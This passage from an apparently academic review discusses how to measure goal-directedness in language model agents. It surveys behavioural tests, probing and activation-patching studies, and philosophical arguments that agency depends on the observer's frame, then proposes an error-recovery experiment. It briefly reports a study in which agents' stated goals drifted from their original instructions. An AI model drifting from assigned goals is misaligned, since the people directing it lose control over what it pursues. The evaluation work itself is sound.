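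Two of the tasks are closer to error recovery. In one, random actions replaced 20% of the model's own while it was building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed nearly as well as their abilities allowed, though not perfectly. In the other, the model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a height set in advance, and the model could then rebuild or give up. The models' readiness to rebuild roughly matched their goal-directedness on the main tasks, except for the three Gemini models. This weakens the result, because they make up three of the eight models and include one of the two best.

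A model can score low even if its behaviour is directed at a goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be aiming for brevity instead. They also left out runs that didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which would exclude some of the cases in which an agent got stuck. They ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length, because these often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence of how fully the agents of December 2026 use their abilities, but the method would work just as well on them.

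### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, and the researchers compared its moves with the shortest route.

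The agent's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. An agent that learned in training that keys are worth having would behave this way. Runs with a door would not reveal this, because the agent needs the key in those runs.

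Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Other probes used the activity just after the model had reasoned to predict its next move, and were correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contained information about the goal and the model's upcoming moves.

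It is less clear whether the model used the information in the form the probes found. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often moving sensibly towards the wrong location for the goal. But on an open grid two of the four moves are often right, so some of this agreement would occur by chance. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction predicted its moves less well than the real grid did.

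The researchers also replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different position. Replacing it at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it at all layers always changed the move, but that is close to giving the model a different grid, so the result can't be used to locate where the goal information affects the move.

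Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, give stronger evidence that a model uses the goals it encodes. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write programs with two to four parts, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They found 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier text, whose combined output showed which part the model would write next, several tokens before it began. When they inserted this output while the model was writing a program in another language, the model usually wrote the same operation in that language. When they made 250 heads read a different task description partway through a program, the model switched to the next part of that other task about 94% of the time.

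Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model doesn't carry its goal forward from one word to the next. It seems to reread the task description, compare it with what it has written, and do what is left. If agents work this way, they depend on the task description staying in the context window. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be one continuous state, as some theories of human intention require. The findings may not apply to error recovery, because models of this size didn't reliably keep pursuing a goal when the researchers planted obstacles.

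### Whether the goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can describe a goal at many levels of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and each description may fit what it does. The same problem arises in the voice-message case. The agent may have been trying to answer Steinberger's question, to reply to every message, or to turn audio into text, and all three goals predict the same steps.

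MacDermott and colleagues also consider a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can bring it closer to cheese, so their measure gives every behaviour a score of zero. That score is reasonable for a mouse that wanders about, but a hungry mouse that searches every corner gets zero too. An agent looking for a program that isn't on the machine is in a similar position. If there is a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. Agents that work with people or other agents are in that situation most of the time.

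Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a system's internals doesn't settle whether its behaviour is directed at a goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but did no better than chance at telling from the weights which task a network had learned. Goals can therefore be hard to read from weights, but Sen Sharma and colleagues learned much more by reading a single model's activity while it was working.

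Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They start from conditions close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer. They call these choices together a reference frame:

- We can draw the boundary of a software agent around the model alone or around the model and its harness. A retry by the harness is the agent's own action only in the second case.
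- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our description.
- Every system has some goal that fits its behaviour. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.
- A model with fixed weights adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting. It doesn't adapt if we require it to change how it responds to the same input.

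*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly argues that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, so it may be impossible even in principle to sort systems into agents and non-agents by their behaviour.

Agency may still be measurable even if it depends on a frame of reference. Speed also depends on one, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Researchers can likewise state the boundary, the goal and the alternative hypotheses before a test, so that anyone who repeats it can check the result. They can also try several reasonable frames and see whether the result changes. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have even a precise mathematical definition of a frame for agency.

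Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose a frame by how well it predicts behaviour. This would rule out attributing a goal to the broken thermostat, because the goal adds nothing to the prediction that "the output is always 20". Further tests can distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour. If Steinberger had sent a recording of traffic noise, an agent whose goal was to answer his question would probably have asked what he meant, while one whose goal was to turn audio into text might have returned a useless transcript. Tests cannot exclude every alternative, but the same is true of most scientific explanations. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

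### An experiment on recovery

None of these studies measured whether an agent's recovery from errors on a real computer is directed at its goal. An experiment could do so by giving an agent voice recordings and a program that normally returns the transcript and length of each. In half the runs, the agent has to answer a question asked in the recording, and in the other half it only has to report the recording's length. The researchers then block the program, so that the agent gets the same error message in both cases.

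The best next step now depends on the goal. To answer the question, the agent needs another way to transcribe the recording, such as an online service. To report the recording's length, it can read the file's header, which is faster and free. An agent that has merely learned to respond to this error by using an online service would do so in both cases.

Suppose the agent takes the step that suits its goal 90% of the time. Someone who knows only the error message can only guess between the two steps, since each occurs in half the runs. Someone who also knows the goal gains 0.53 bits per run, as in the example of the mouse. About 19 independent runs would then give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that the goal makes a difference. If the agent took the suitable step only 60% of the time, reaching the same odds would take about 340 runs.

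The obstacle should vary while the goal stays the same. The program could be missing, its password could have expired, or it could return the transcript of a different recording without an error message. An agent that gets past only one of these may have learned only a remedy for that error. The researchers should also keep some combinations of goal and obstacle out of any data they use to fit their rules. A list of rules can match any behaviour if it has an entry for every combination, but with 20 goals and 20 obstacles it needs 400 entries and still can't predict what the agent will do when it meets a twenty-first obstacle.

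Another test would be to change the goal partway through. For example, the agent could learn that only the length matters after it has begun looking for another transcription service. If it keeps transcribing, its earlier activity predicts its behaviour better than its current goal does. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift by switching the goals of language model agents during a run. The longer the agents spent on an intermediate phase, the further their stated goals strayed from the one they originally received.

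Several controls are necessary:

- **Ability.** The researchers should first ask the agent directly to use each alternative route, as Everitt and colleagues did with their subtasks. If it can use the online service in 95% of runs when told to, but does so in only 57% after the error, it is using 60% of its ability.
- **The harness.** They should switch off automatic retries, and then repeat some runs with the retries on to see how much these contribute.
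- **Permission.** If the instructions forbid a route, the hypothesis about the goal has to include that restriction. Otherwise an agent that obeys would seem less goal-directed than one that breaks the rules. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about people, for whom it is good to make money but not by fraud.
- **Search.** A simple search program should get the same tools, the same time and the same number of commands, along with a list of commands that have been useful on other tasks.

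Longer routes to a solution make the comparison with the search program more informative. Suppose the list has 200 commands and each system may run 30. If a single command solves the problem, a program that tries them in random order finds it 15% of the time. If the solution needs two particular commands in the right order, the program can try only 15 of the 40,000 possible pairs, so its chance falls to about 0.04%. A second version of the program could use the same language model to propose commands from the error message, without giving it the goal. This version would be much harder to beat, because it has all the model's general knowledge about which commands tend to follow which errors.

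### What the results could show

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Recovery disappears when the retries are off | The harness was responsible for it |
| The agent takes the same next step under both goals | It responds to the error, whatever the goal |
| The step suits the goal, but only in familiar combinations | A list of learned rules could explain the behaviour |
| The step also suits the goal in new combinations | The goal predicts the recovery better than the rules do |
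| The simple search program recovers just as often | These obstacles can't distinguish the agent from simple search |
| The agent does better than the model that wasn't told the goal | Knowing the goal improves its choice of steps |

Together, the fourth and sixth results would be good evidence that the agent's recovery is goal-directed, in the sense that Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues use. The agent could still be searching, since a search can also be directed at a goal, but the results would rule out a search that just tries whatever usually follows such an error.

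Negative results would need more careful interpretation, because an agent that takes the same step under both goals might have a good reason, such as expecting the user to ask for a transcript next. The researchers could look for such explanations in the agent's recorded reasoning, and could test this one by stating in the instructions that nobody will need a transcript.

The more demanding accounts of agency set conditions that this experiment doesn't test. On Davidson's account, a representation of the goal must cause the action in the right way. Researchers could get closer to testing this with an open model by transferring its internal activity from a run about the question to one about the length, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with programming tasks. If the agent then looked for a transcription service, they would know that this activity influences its choice of route. They would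 still have to argue that the activity is a reason and that it causes the action in the right way.

No results could show that the agent endorses its goal, as Frankfurt's account of persons requires, because an agent could choose every step to suit a goal without having any attitude towards that goal. The runs are too short to test whether the agent has policies in Bratman's sense. Passing would not be evidence of agency on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, which requires an agent to maintain itself.
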